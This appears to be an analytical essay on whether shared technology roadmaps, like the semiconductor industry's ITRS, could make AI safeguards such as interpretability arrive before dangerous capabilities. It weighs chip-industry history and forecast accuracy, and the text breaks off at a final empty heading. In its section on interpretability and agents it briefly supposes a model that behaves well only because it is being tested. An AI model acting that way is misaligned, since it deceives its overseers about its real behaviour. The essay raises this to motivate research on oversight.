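# Can technology roadmaps steer the order in which AI capabilities arrive?

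## The argument that a roadmap could set the order of AI capabilities

A technology roadmap is a plan that many organisations write and publish together, listing the technical advances their field needs and when it needs them. The best-known roadmaps come from the semiconductor industry, which began producing them in the early 1990s. Some people who worry about AI risks hope a similar plan could influence which AI capabilities arrive first, so that ways of inspecting and controlling AI systems are working before the systems that most need them are built.

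A roadmap could set the order of AI capabilities only if they arrive one by one, and so far they have. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) gives the example that models in 2024 could solve complex physics problems but still miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". It singles out three capabilities as grave risks: sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A defence against any of these may not be ready when the capability arrives. Order has also mattered for past technologies. Anders Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development* that there was no strong reason for vaccines to come after long-range sea voyages, and that the opposite order would have spared the New World its great pandemics. Differential technology development is the usual name for the general policy of changing the relative timing of technologies so that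 those that reduce risk come first.

### Roadmaps, forecasts and targets

In *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping*, a guide written at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Garcia and Bray (1997) insist that a roadmap start from a need rather than a favoured solution. Their example is a car that goes further on a gallon. Planners have to begin with the mileage, even though lightweight composites might be the answer. They then set performance targets, identify the areas of technology involved, compare the ways of meeting each target and how long each would take, and recommend which to pursue. In the chip industry, the need was to keep making circuits smaller and cheaper. For the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2005), 1,288 experts worked out what that would take, in year-by-year tables running to 2020.

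The AI field already has shared research agendas. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists research problems and has more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries. Its organisers wanted safety research to keep pace with capabilities. Adding dates to such a list of priorities would make it a roadmap.

A roadmap needs more than dates, though. A forecast states what its author expects to happen, whether or not the author wants it to. Sandberg notes that solar modules have become about 20% cheaper with every doubling of the total volume shipped. An analyst who extends that curve into the next decade is forecasting. Roadmap planners rely on forecasts too. *Technology planning*, by the engineering association IEEE, describes how they project when some measure of cost or performance will cross a threshold and schedule the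 next step around it.

A target states what its author wants others to achieve. In 2005, the chip roadmap's drafters set 2012 as the year factories would begin volume production on 450 mm silicon wafers. They explained that the date was less a forecast than a way to get their working groups to concentrate on the engineering. The same table of dates can serve as both a target and a forecast. The drafters conceded that people had sometimes seen the roadmap as a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that this was to some extent true because companies had used it to compare themselves with each other. A forecast is self-fulfilling when it comes true partly because people acted on it, and much of the hope that a roadmap could set the order of AI capabilities depends on that effect.

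A company's product plan covers what one firm means to build, and the firm can change it without asking anyone. Motorola was an early user of such in-house planning in the 1970s, according to IEEE's *Roadmaps (technology Planning)*. A regulation, unlike a product plan, is binding. The United Nations protocol on blinding laser weapons, in force since 1998, forbids the states that joined it to use lasers designed to blind. But the chip companies' 2005 roadmap states that taking part commits no company to meeting the targets.

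### Order and pace

The order in which AI capabilities arrive is different from the pace at which they arrive. Delaying all of them by a year, for example, would leave the order unchanged. The two are easy to confuse because a call to slow AI down sounds like a call to let safety catch up.

Suppose (the dates are invented) that a dangerous capability is due in 2029 and its safeguard in 2031. If both are delayed by a year, they arrive in 2030 and 2032, still two years apart. If all research slows to half speed from the start of 2027, they arrive in 2031 and 2035, and the gap doubles to four years. Reversing the original order requires speeding up the safeguard, delaying the dangerous capability, or both, by a total of more than two years. Slowing the overall pace may still do good without changing the order, since it gives lawmakers and institutions time to prepare.

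*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the demonstration of a capability from its deployment and from the social change that follows, because the three can come at different times. For a dangerous capability, "arrival" should mean demonstration, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a worry as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. But a safeguard protects nobody until developers use it, so it arrives first only if they are using it before the dangerous capability is demonstrated.

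### Interpretability, agents and brain emulation

Interpretability is research that explains an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings. It is needed because developers design the training procedure but don't specify what the model learns from it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what anyone understands about how they do it, and they warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

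Agentic AI is AI that pursues a goal through many steps and actions with little human direction. The glossary to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists creating files, acting on the web and delegating tasks to other agents as examples of such actions. An agent may carry out a bad idea before anyone reads about it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice has no effect until someone follows it.

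Some people therefore want interpretability to mature before *highly capable* agents arrive, though agents of some kind are already at work. Testers who watch only behaviour can miss a model that behaves well because it is being tested, and a reliable way to inspect a model's internals would be most useful for the systems that people supervise least. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described a race between interpretability and AI as a whole. He wrote that AI was ahead and moving quickly, so researchers would have to hurry if interpretability was to "mature in time to matter". VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes Anthropic's target, which is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

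Whole brain emulation, called uploading in older writing, is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. The reason to want it before advanced AI is that an emulation of a decent person would presumably start with that person's values, and people have long practice in judging each other's values. A trained AI could instead have goals that nobody chose or recognises.

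### The five premises

The argument that a roadmap could bring about either of these orders takes five steps.

1. A shared roadmap changes what developers do. If companies would have built the same things in the same years anyway, the roadmap merely describes their plans. Chips are the hopeful precedent, though perhaps a lonely one: Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, knew of no other global high-technology industry in which all the major producers coordinated the direction and pace of new manufacturing technology in detail.

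2. Planners can foresee, well enough to plan, the order in which capabilities will become feasible. Sometimes this is easy. Emanuel Swedenborg saw in 1714 that a flying machine would need a motor with enough force for its weight, so the motor had to come first. But no plan could have reversed that order. The orders open to steering are those between technologies that develop independently, and for the same reason they are harder to foresee.

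3. Planners can know in advance which order is safer. Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, a paper of 2002, wanted superintelligence before advanced nanotechnology, on the grounds that a superintelligence would help people survive nanotechnology while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Then he allowed an exception. If it matters that superintelligence should come by way of uploading, nanotechnology would be a great help in getting there. One change of mind about uploading, in other words, and the case for his preferred order is a good deal weaker.

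4. Researchers can advance the protective capability without bringing the dangerous one closer. Two technologies are coupled when work on one also speeds up the other. A researcher who finds out why a model loses its way in long tasks has explained something about the model, and has also told its engineers what to fix.

5. Those able to build the dangerous capability will wait, or somebody can make them wait. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. The premise requires less than prevention, since developers have to hold off only until the safeguard works. Then again, they may have no idea how long that will be.

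### A strong conclusion and a weak one

Someone might draw either of two conclusions from these premises. The stronger one, which needs more support, is that a roadmap can set the order so that the safeguard reliably comes first. The weaker one is that a roadmap can slightly shift the relative speeds of development.

For the strong conclusion the fifth premise looks indispensable, because a single developer who doesn't wait is enough to spoil the order. It can be relaxed, however, if acceleration alone suffices. Say the danger leads the safeguard by *g* years. Funders bring the safeguard forward by *a* years, a fraction *c* of that speed-up spills over to the danger, and the danger's developers wait *w* years. Then the safeguard comes first if

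*a*(1 − *c*) + *w* > *g*.

Suppose the lead is two years, as in the invented dates, and nobody waits (*w* = 0). With no spillover, funders have to bring the safeguard forward by more than two years. If half of the speed-up spills over, they have to bring it forward by more than four. If the spillover is complete (*c* = 1), no amount of acceleration is enough, and the argument depends entirely on waiting. Relaxing premise 5 therefore makes the argument depend more on premise 4.

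Speeding up a protective technology is still an attractive alternative to holding another one back because, as Sandberg argues, it requires less agreement. Everyone who could build a technology must agree to hold it back, which gets harder as their number grows. But one willing funder can be enough to speed up a protective technology, even if others are mistaken about its value.

Even then, the argument depends partly on the people building the dangerous capability. They no longer have to wait, but they do have to adopt the safeguard once it exists. According to Casper and Mindermann's report, many recent AI incidents were preventable with methods that developers already had, which is some reason not to take adoption for granted.

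The weak conclusion can hold even if a roadmap moves only some developers or funders, the forecasts behind it are rough, and there is partial spillover. How much the roadmap helps depends on the expected gap between the danger and the safeguard, and on how uncertain that gap is. If forecasters expect the danger to arrive two years before the safeguard, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of three years, the safeguard has about a 25% chance of coming first. A roadmap that shortens the expected gap by six months raises this to about 31%. For a severe risk, that increase would be well worth a planning exercise. But if the forecasters were sure of the two-year gap to within a few months, shortening it by six months would make practically no difference to the safeguard's chance of coming first.

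The chip industry's history is the main test of premise 1, that a shared roadmap changes what developers do. The accuracy of its roadmaps bears on premise 2, about foreseeing the order, as do earlier plans and forecasts for AI. The methods people have proposed for choosing which technologies should come first are a test of premise 3. Putting brain emulation before advanced AI, or interpretability before highly capable agents, would require premises 2, 3 and 4 all to hold. Premise 4 also depends on whether developers can advance or withhold one AI capability without the others, and premise 5 depends on who could hold a capability back, and for how long.

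## How the semiconductor roadmap changed the pace of chipmaking

American chip companies began planning together because they were losing ground to Japan. In the late 1970s the Japanese government and the country's chipmakers started joint research projects, which most observers credited with a great improvement in Japanese manufacturing. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, warned that the decline of American chipmakers was a matter of national security. The government responded with SEMATECH, a research consortium with a budget of $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. At first it admitted only American companies, and Flamm notes that it turned away the Japanese company NEC in 1988, although NEC had a factory in the United States.

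The roadmap grew out of SEMATECH's early planning workshops and a more ambitious government exercise. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee brought nearly a hundred people together to see whether the industry could get about one generation of technology ahead of its own forecasts by 2000, and they drew up a plan. Spencer and Seidel, who both worked at SEMATECH (Spencer ran it), recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004) that people in the industry generally thought the speed-up possible but wondered whether it would pay. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), companies disliked the idea of skipping a generation and shortened the generations instead.

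The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, then took over the work, led by Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas for three days. They split into 11 working groups and listed what the industry would need for each of the next five chip generations, up to 2007. The association revised the plan in 1994 and 1997 as the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*. Spencer and Seidel put the cost of the process at about $1 million a year, very little compared with SEMATECH's budget.

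The roadmap soon became international because the best tools and materials came from companies all over the world. SEMATECH began working with foreign chipmakers in 1995. From 1998, experts from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the Americans in producing the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, or ITRS. IEEE's *What is the IRDS™?* gives 2015 as the ITRS's last year, after a reorganisation that widened its scope from chips to whole systems. Flamm (2017), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, counts an incomplete 2012 edition as the last official one, and adds that Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then.

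IEEE launched a successor in 2016, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which it describes as "a set of predictions". As of August 2026, the newest edition listed in IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* is the 2025 update. The United States also has its own roadmap again. The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a non-profit consortium, published one for microelectronics and advanced packaging in 2023, and Semiconductor Digest compared its purpose to that of the ITRS. More than 370 people from 132 organisations contributed to the second edition, published in October 2025 with funding from the US Commerce Department. SRC intends to move on to a roadmap centred on digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real equipment and processes.

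### Why chipmakers and suppliers needed a common date

A technology node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named after a feature size such as 250 nanometres (nm). Each new node makes the smallest features about 30% narrower, so a component takes up roughly half the area. A factory moving to a new node needs new lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and matching equipment to deposit materials, etch them away and polish the surface. Different companies make these machines. If the lithography machine is ready on time but the etching tool is a year late, the factory can't make the new chips, and the lithography company has an expensive product that nobody can use yet.

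The roadmap's working groups dealt with this by agreeing on dates and requirements for every part of the process. Their organisers circulated a draft before the 1992 workshop. At the workshop, the groups alternated between separate and joint sessions until they agreed or took the dispute to an open debate. The lithography group, for example, had to settle its plans with the groups responsible for wiring and for materials. The groups also divided up the cost of processing a wafer, with 35% for lithography and 25% for metal layers and etching.

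The next step was to find the requirements that nobody knew how to meet. In the tables of the international editions, a red cell marks a requirement with no known solution fit for manufacturing. Companies and funders could see from the red cells which missing part would hold up everything else, and when. Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap to help set its priorities for chip research, and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around it. In at least one clear case, the roadmap shifted funding. The 1992 participants concluded that investment was out of balance between factory technology and areas such as design, testing and packaging, and SEMATECH's board ordered new programmes in those areas in 1993.

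Rivals who meet to agree on dates would normally attract antitrust scrutiny. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 partially exempted registered research consortia in the United States from antitrust law. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes the act as important in making the roadmap feasible.

A table of payoffs shows why a published date could be effective even though nobody had to meet it. Suppose a chipmaker and a supplier each decide whether to prepare for the next node in two years or three. The numbers are invented, and the chipmaker's payoff is listed first.

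| | Supplier prepares for two years | Supplier prepares for three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker prepares for two years** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **Chipmaker prepares for three years** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

The chipmaker and the supplier both do best if both are ready in two years. But a company that is ready before the other has spent money and gets no return on it, so preparing for two years makes sense only if the other is likely to do the same. If the chipmaker thinks the supplier will be ready in two years with probability *p*, preparing for two years is worth 3*p* on average and preparing for three is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the two-year plan is better when *p* is above one half.

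That requirement is much harder to meet with many suppliers than with one. If a chipmaker needs ten suppliers, any of whom can delay the node, and their delays are independent, each must be about 93% likely to be ready for there to be an even chance that all ten are. Without a common plan, companies might all stay on the three-year cycle even though they would all prefer the two-year one. A date that the whole industry helped choose can become self-fulfilling because it gives each company a reason to expect the others to be ready.

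A chipmaker cannot sell a 250 nm chip without the etching tool, so it has a strong reason to want the slowest supplier to catch up. An AI company, however, can sell an agent without a reliable way to inspect the agent's reasoning, so it has much less reason to want the two to arrive together, unless customers or the law demand it.

### Flamm's evidence that the cycle became faster

In its 1992 long-range plan, SEMATECH set out to shorten the interval between nodes from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap nevertheless kept the historical three-year interval and scheduled the 250 nm node for 1998, but the node arrived a year early. The 1997 roadmap used two-year intervals, and the industry kept to them for the next two nodes. The 130 nm node, which the 1994 roadmap had scheduled for 2004, arrived in 2001.

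Flamm's 2004 paper contains a simple model of how a faster cycle lowers costs. If processing a given area of silicon costs about the same from one node to the next, and each node halves the area of a component, the component's cost also halves. With a new node every three years, the cost falls by 21% a year, and with one every two years it falls by 29%. After six years, the component costs a quarter of its original cost on the slower cycle and an eighth on the faster one.

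Flamm later estimated how much this contributed to the fall in the price of microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs. Their quality-adjusted price, which is roughly the price of a given level of performance, fell by about 62% a year between 1995 and 1999. Flamm attributes around half of the decline in this period to cheaper manufacturing, and the other half to better chip design and everything else. Within the manufacturing half, perhaps one-sixth to one-third came from the move to a two-year cycle. (Counting nodes gives the upper figure: in six years the faster cycle brings three new nodes where the slower one brings two, so one in three is extra.) The faster cycle's share of the whole decline is therefore between

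1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12 and 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6,

or roughly 8 to 17%.

Flamm considers this an underestimate. Smaller transistors can also be faster, because electrons have less far to travel, and the price per transistor doesn't reflect that. The division into two halves is somewhat artificial, since engineers often come up with new designs because cheaper transistors make them worthwhile. Flamm adds that manufacturing became more important after the period of the estimate. Around 2003 and 2004, heat and power consumption stopped designers from raising processor speeds as they had before, and cheaper transistors then accounted for most of the remaining fall in price.

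But the estimate could also overstate the roadmap's effect, because the 8 to 17% is the contribution of the faster cycle, whatever caused it. If chipmakers would have moved to a two-year cycle without any roadmap, the roadmap's own contribution was close to zero. Much of the evidence that the roadmap mattered also comes from people who had something to do with it. Flamm, as a US official, had a significant part in devising the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign companies, and he worked with SEMATECH as a consultant in the 2000s. Spencer and Seidel were insiders too. However, Flamm also supplies some of the best evidence that the roadmap didn't matter.

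### Coordination, competition or a self-fulfilling forecast

Competition is the obvious alternative to the roadmap as an explanation for the faster pace. By the 1990s Korean companies had become major producers and Taiwanese ones were growing quickly, and Flamm agrees that introducing new technology faster was a logical response. Intel also had to catch up. Memory chips had driven its manufacturing technology, and it stopped making them in 1985, so by the late 1980s its factories were well behind. According to Flamm's 2017 paper, Intel began using new nodes three years after the memory makers in 1991, one year after them in 1995, and at the same time in 1997. It caught up by adopting a new node every two years while everyone else took three.

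These figures make the early arrival of the 250 nm node look less impressive. If Intel reached 350 nm in 1995, a year behind the memory makers, then the memory makers must have reached it in 1994 and taken three years to get to 250 nm. Only Intel took two. The dates are in whole years, so this is rough, but it suggests that the first two-year interval may have been Intel catching up rather than the whole industry speeding up. But Intel kept to a roughly two-year cycle until 2014, even though it had nobody left to catch up with after 1997, and the industry's roadmaps had adopted that cycle too.

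Prices are an unreliable guide to the pace of technology because competition can lower them without any technical change. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, find that the price swings of those years reflected changes in profit margins as well as in costs, though they also think technology probably did speed up in the mid-1990s. Flamm's own price table shows that prices for diodes and other simple parts, which depend little on the newest nodes, went from rising about 4% a year in 1991–95 to falling 9% a year in 1995–99. The change for memory chips was far larger, as would be expected from a faster cycle, but something else was evidently also pushing prices down across the industry.

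A third explanation is that chipmakers had been following a self-fulfilling forecast long before they had a roadmap. Moore's law is the expectation that the number of components on a chip will double at regular intervals. Moore predicted in 1965 that it would double every year, and in 1975 that it would soon double every two years; the industry settled on 18 months. Physics didn't require any of these rates. Flamm suggests that companies kept to the timetable because each expected its competitors to do so, even where a slower one might have been more profitable for all of them. Mollick (2006) notes that academics and journalists treat Moore's law as the leading example of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but finds that view hard to square with how the law performed. Because people kept revising the prediction, it guided the industry less than its reputation suggests.

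The historian Christophe Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, ties the three explanations together. Intel could keep to Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment it needed. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and pace of everyone's work. Lécuyer argues that this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s. If so, Intel wanted speed for competitive reasons and used a forecast and a roadmap to get its suppliers to keep up. That still supports premise 1, that a shared roadmap changes what developers do, but it may do so mainly when the strongest developer wants it to.

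The most useful evidence for deciding between these explanations would be the suppliers' internal schedules before and after each edition. If coordination mattered, suppliers should have brought their dates forward after an edition came out, especially for the parts in red. If competition was the cause, pressure from customers should have moved the dates first, and the roadmap should have caught up later. The date of the move to a two-year cycle matters for the same reason. Roadmaps published after 2004 put it in 1998, after the 1997 edition had adopted it, whereas Aizcorbe and colleagues put it nearer the middle of the decade. If the earlier date is right, the 1997 edition partly recorded a change that was already under way. That would not rule out coordination, because SEMATECH had been working towards a two-year cycle since 1992.

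Flamm doubts that anyone can separate the effect of coordinating the work from the effect of announcing a faster date, since a credible announcement might by itself have persuaded suppliers to hurry. There is some evidence that announcements alone are not enough. The 2005 edition's target of 2012 for production on 450 mm wafers slipped to between 2014 and 2016, according to Allan (2010), and by 2017 the industry still hadn't made the change. The two-year cycle ended at about the same time as the ITRS, but that doesn't show that the roadmap had sustained the pace, because shrinking transistors had also become harder and more expensive, which would have slowed the industry with or without a roadmap.

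The roadmap probably did make the cycle faster, or at least helped to keep it fast. Competition explains why a chipmaker would want a two-year cycle, but not how dozens of separate suppliers were ready at the same time for each new node. Nobody knows how much slower the industry would have been without a roadmap. The order of the nodes was never in doubt, since no company was going to make 180 nm chips before 250 nm ones, so any effect the roadmap had was on pace. The 1993 programmes in design, testing and packaging are closer to what people want for AI, because the planners noticed that some technologies were lagging and put money into them.

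### The calls for a slower cycle

Every node requires expensive research and new equipment, and people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower cycle that would give companies longer to earn the money back. The 1999 edition of the ITRS projected a return to three years between nodes. Chipmakers ignored it and introduced 130 nm in 2001, two years after 180 nm. The 2000 edition kept the two-year cycle for the near future and put off the return to three years until after 2005. Allan's slides on the 2009 edition still list a return to the three-year cycle among the assumptions.

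In 2004 Flamm had worried that companies might use the roadmap to agree on slower progress, since fierce competitors from all over the world were now negotiating the industry's targets together. "What the roadmap gives," he wrote, "the roadmap can also take away." Five years later he reported that calls to slow down had mostly gone unanswered. A company that slows down gains no advantage over its rivals if they slow down too, and may lose a great deal if they don't.

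The payoffs for two rival chipmakers are therefore quite different from those for a chipmaker and its supplier. These numbers are also invented, and the first company's payoff comes first.

| | Second company stays at two years | Second company slows to three |
|---|---|---|
| **First company stays at two years** | 2, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First company slows to three years** | 0, 4 | 3, 3 |

Both companies would earn more on the slower cycle, 3 each instead of 2. But each company earns more by staying at two years, whatever the other does: 2 instead of 0 if its rival is fast, and 4 instead of 3 if its rival is slow. So neither slows down. A supplier that believes the published date has a reason to keep to it, but a chipmaker that expects its rival to slow down still has a reason to stay fast, because it would earn 4 instead of 3.

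The result depends on the payoff of 4 for being the only fast company. If that payoff were just 2.5, two companies that trusted each other could both slow down, and neither would gain by speeding up again. A published date might then have been enough to coordinate the slowdown. The roadmap's 1999 edition gave such a date and chipmakers didn't keep to it, so either a company could gain by speeding up alone or they didn't trust each other to stay slow.

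A binding agreement with penalties could have changed the payoffs, but the roadmap had no penalties. Adding them would have been legally awkward, because companies that punish each other for innovating too quickly are behaving much like a cartel, and the antitrust exemption existed to help them do research. Rival AI developers who would have to wait for a safeguard face the payoffs in the second table, so premise 5, that they will wait or somebody can make them, needs support from something other than a roadmap.

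The chip industry eventually slowed down. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to the 14 nm node in 2014. In 2017 Intel, which had been the quickest to adopt new nodes, expected its next one no earlier than late 2018. The roadmap's drafters had first called for a slower cycle 15 years before 2014, but the slowdown came because the next node was late.

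## What the semiconductor roadmap predicted correctly and what it missed

Premise 2, that planners can foresee the order in which capabilities will become feasible, should be more likely to hold in chipmaking than in almost any other field. The industry had spent decades shrinking the same basic transistor, and many of the roadmap's contributors worked for the companies that would shrink it further. If their forecasts went wrong, forecasts for a field with less regular progress will probably go wrong more often.

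The ITRS looked about 15 years ahead and published a new edition every two years, so later editions can be used to check earlier ones. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2001) also gives its dates a definite meaning by defining the year of production as the year of the first shipment from a factory making more than 10,000 units. The table below compares some of the roadmap's dates and values with what happened. Half pitch is half the distance from one line of a circuit to the next, and EUV is extreme ultraviolet light, which the most advanced lithography machines now use.

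| Edition | Expected | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 130 nm half pitch in 2002 | 2001 | 1 year early |
| 1999 | 100 nm half pitch in 2005 | 2003 | 2 years early |
| 2001 | 22 nm half pitch in 2016 | 2016 or 2017 | At most about 1 year late |
| 1999 | 2.1 GHz clock in 2001 | About 2.1 GHz | None |
| 2001 | 4.0 GHz clock in 2004 | 3.8 GHz | 5% too high |
| 2001 | 6.7 GHz clock in 2007 | 4.7 GHz | 43% too high |
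| 2001 | 19.3 GHz clock in 2013 | Under 7.6 GHz in 2014 | At least 2.5 times too high |
| 2001 | 157 nm lithography by 2007 | Never in volume production | Never arrived |
| 2001 | EUV possible from 2007; EUV or a rival needed by 2010 | About 2019 | 9 to 12 years late |
| 2005 | EUV most likely in 2013 | About 2019 | 6 years late |
| 2015 | EUV in 2018 | 2018 or 2019 | At most 1 year late |
| 2001 | 450 mm wafers by 2013 | Not in use by 2017 | More than 4 years late |

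### Feature size

The roadmap's drafters were too cautious about feature size at first. Gargini and Doering, who chaired the ITRS and its American side, reported in *A high-level view* (2002) that the industry had reached 130 nm a year ahead of the 1999 schedule and should reach 100 nm two years ahead. They were right about 100 nm, which the ITRS's *Lithography* (2003) lists for 2003. The 1999 schedule was off by a third of the forecast period in both cases, one year in three and two years in six, because the drafters kept expecting the industry to return to a three-year cycle. Kahng, who led the roadmap's design group, told a summer school in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) that memory chips should return to that cycle after 2001, and added, "so we have said before".

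The roadmap's caution made its long-term forecast more accurate. The 2001 edition forecast a half pitch of 22 nm in 2016 for both memory chips and processors. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2015) gives 24 nm for memory and 26 nm for processors in 2015, and projects 22 nm and 18 nm for 2017. Interpolating between those years gives about 23 nm and 22 nm for 2016, very close to the forecast made 15 years earlier. Extending the two-year cycle from 130 nm in 2001 would have given about 9 nm.

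This comparison uses measured dimensions because node names had stopped matching them. The 2015 edition mentions a 22 nm-node chip design, published in 2012, whose tightest wiring had a half pitch of 40 nm. That chip was four years ahead of the 2001 schedule by its node name but about a year behind by its wiring.

Forecasts for other dimensions changed much more from one edition to the next. The gate is the part of a transistor that switches the current, and a shorter gate makes the transistor faster. Gargini and Doering note that the 1999 edition implied a gate length of 25 nm in about 2013, whereas the 2001 edition forecast it for 2007. The date moved partly because chipmakers had started trimming gates after printing them, which made them shorter than lithography alone could.

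### Clock frequency

A processor's clock frequency is the number of working cycles it completes each second. The 2001 edition's tables, which Kahng reproduces, start at 1,684 MHz in 2001 and rise to 6,739 MHz in 2007, 11,511 MHz in 2010 and 28,751 MHz in 2016. The growth rates are

(6,739 / 1,684)^(1/6) − 1 ≈ 26% a year up to 2007, and

(28,751 / 6,739)^(1/9) − 1 ≈ 17% a year after that.

In Kahng's chart, the 2001 edition's model has clock frequency doubling roughly every three years until 2010 and every five years after that. Some accounts attribute growth of 41% a year to that edition, but the chart gives that rate, a doubling every two years, as the historical trend. The drafters expected a marked slowdown, but the actual one was much greater. The 2007 edition started again from 4.7 GHz with growth of about 8% a year, and later editions cut that to about 4%.

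The short-range forecasts were good. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that processor makers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 edition had forecast for 2001. The 2001 edition forecast 3.99 GHz for 2004, and Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor that November. Ten years later, standard commercial processors had still not doubled that speed, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014). The drafters had been fairly restrained for their time. In April 2002, Intel's chief technology officer, Pat Gelsinger, expected 30 GHz by 2010, nearly three times the roadmap's figure.

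Heat was what stopped the rise. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to *CV*²*f*, where *C* is the capacitance it has to charge, *V* is the supply voltage and *f* is the clock frequency. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension to 0.7 of its previous size. The capacitance falls to about 0.7 and the area to 0.49. If they also cut the voltage to 0.7 and raise the frequency by a factor of 1.4, the power per unit of area hardly changes:

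0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 1.

But the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) records that chipmakers had been cutting the voltage only to 0.85 with each generation, and doubling the frequency:

0.7 × 0.85² × 2 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 2.1.

On those figures, each generation gives off about twice as much heat per square centimetre as the last. Lowering the voltage further was hard because transistors that switch at a low voltage also leak more current when they are off. In the 2001 tables, the leakage of fast transistors rises a thousandfold by 2016.

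A second limit was that the work could be divided into only so many smaller steps. Dividing it had provided half of the doubling (a factor of 1.4) by reducing what had to happen in each clock cycle, and faster transistors had provided the rest. The 2001 drafters could see that the gains from smaller steps would soon run out, and their model stopped including them at the 90 nm node.

Chipmakers turned to putting several processor cores on each chip. Two cores running at half the frequency and half the voltage of a single core use 2 × (1/2)² × 1/2 = 1/4 of its switching power, and can do as much work if the work divides evenly between them. The 2001 edition also predicted this, with several cores per chip from the 130 nm node onwards.

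The inaccuracy of the clock tables is a little odd, then, because the same edition warned that processors built in the existing way would exceed the power limits of their packaging by more than 20 times by the end of the period. Yet the roadmap did not list the power limit among its reasons for slower clocks until 2007. The drafters evidently knew about the problem and assumed that somebody would find a way round it.

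### EUV, 157 nm light and larger wafers

Finer patterns need light of a shorter wavelength or a better way of focusing it. The smallest half pitch that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is

*k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*,

where *NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and *k* depends on the printing technique but can't fall below 0.25.

For years the industry had moved to shorter wavelengths of light, from 248 nm to 193 nm. In March 1999, Derbyshire (1999), in *SPIE Microlithography '99*, called 157 nm the most likely successor. The ITRS edition published later that year did not settle on one, and Ware (2000), in *So many options, so little time*, complained that it offered up to five methods for 100 nm and seven for 70 nm. By 2001, the roadmap's drafters listed 157 nm light as an option for 2004 and 2007. They also thought no optical method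 could reach the 45 nm half pitch due in 2010, so EUV or one of its rivals would have to be ready by then.

The 157 nm machines needed lenses made of calcium fluoride, and suppliers struggled to make enough of it at the required quality. Calcium fluoride also expands by 19 parts per million per degree as it warms, compared with 0.5 for the usual fused silica (Levinson, 2003). Meanwhile, engineers found that they could improve the 193 nm machines by filling the gap between the lens and the wafer with water, a technique called immersion. Water shortens the wavelength of 193 nm light to about 134 nm, so immersion did more than switching to 157 nm light would have. The 2003 edition called the choice about immersion perhaps the most significant one to be made, and warned that immersion could make 157 nm unnecessary. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2005) no longer expected anyone to use 157 nm light.

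Immersion also postponed the need for EUV. With a numerical aperture of 1.35, the formula gives a limit of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 36 nm, or about 40 nm in practice. Chipmakers then split each pattern into two parts, and later four, and printed the parts separately, which lowered the practical limit to about 20 nm and then 10 nm. Semiconductor Engineering notes that people had been announcing the end of optical lithography since 1977.

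EUV's date slipped repeatedly. The 2001 drafters thought it possible from 2007. In 2003 they thought it possible in 2010 but more likely later, and in 2005 they thought 2013 most likely. It was therefore six to nine years away in 2001 and eight years away in 2005. The ITRS's *Lithography* (2009) still treats it as a future technique. In 2015 the drafters projected that machines would be ready for production in 2018, and Samsung and TSMC did begin volume production with EUV in 2018 and 2019. A few years earlier, a blogger at SemiWiki had seen enough of these delays to conclude that EUV would never work economically. (His post also has the industry still expecting 157 nm light in 2005, but the roadmap itself had dropped it by then.)

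The roadmap was much better at identifying what was holding EUV up than at predicting how long the solution would take to build. Air and lenses absorb light with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, and after eight of them only about 6% (0.7⁸) is left, so the source has to be very powerful. The 2003 edition listed a high-output light source among the most difficult challenges, and 12 years later the roadmap reported that source power had been the biggest issue.

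The plan for 450 mm wafers went wrong for economic reasons. The 2001 tables put their introduction in 2013 and the 2003 tables put it in 2012, but the 2001 tables have no column for 2012, so the plan may not have changed. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of the usual 300 mm wafer, so a factory can make more chips at once. But machines that work across the wafer bit by bit take longer on a larger one. Speakers at a 2014 industry panel said that these machines accounted for 80% of the cost of a wafer, which left little to save. At that point it was still unclear whether the industry would ever switch.

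### Targets or forecasts

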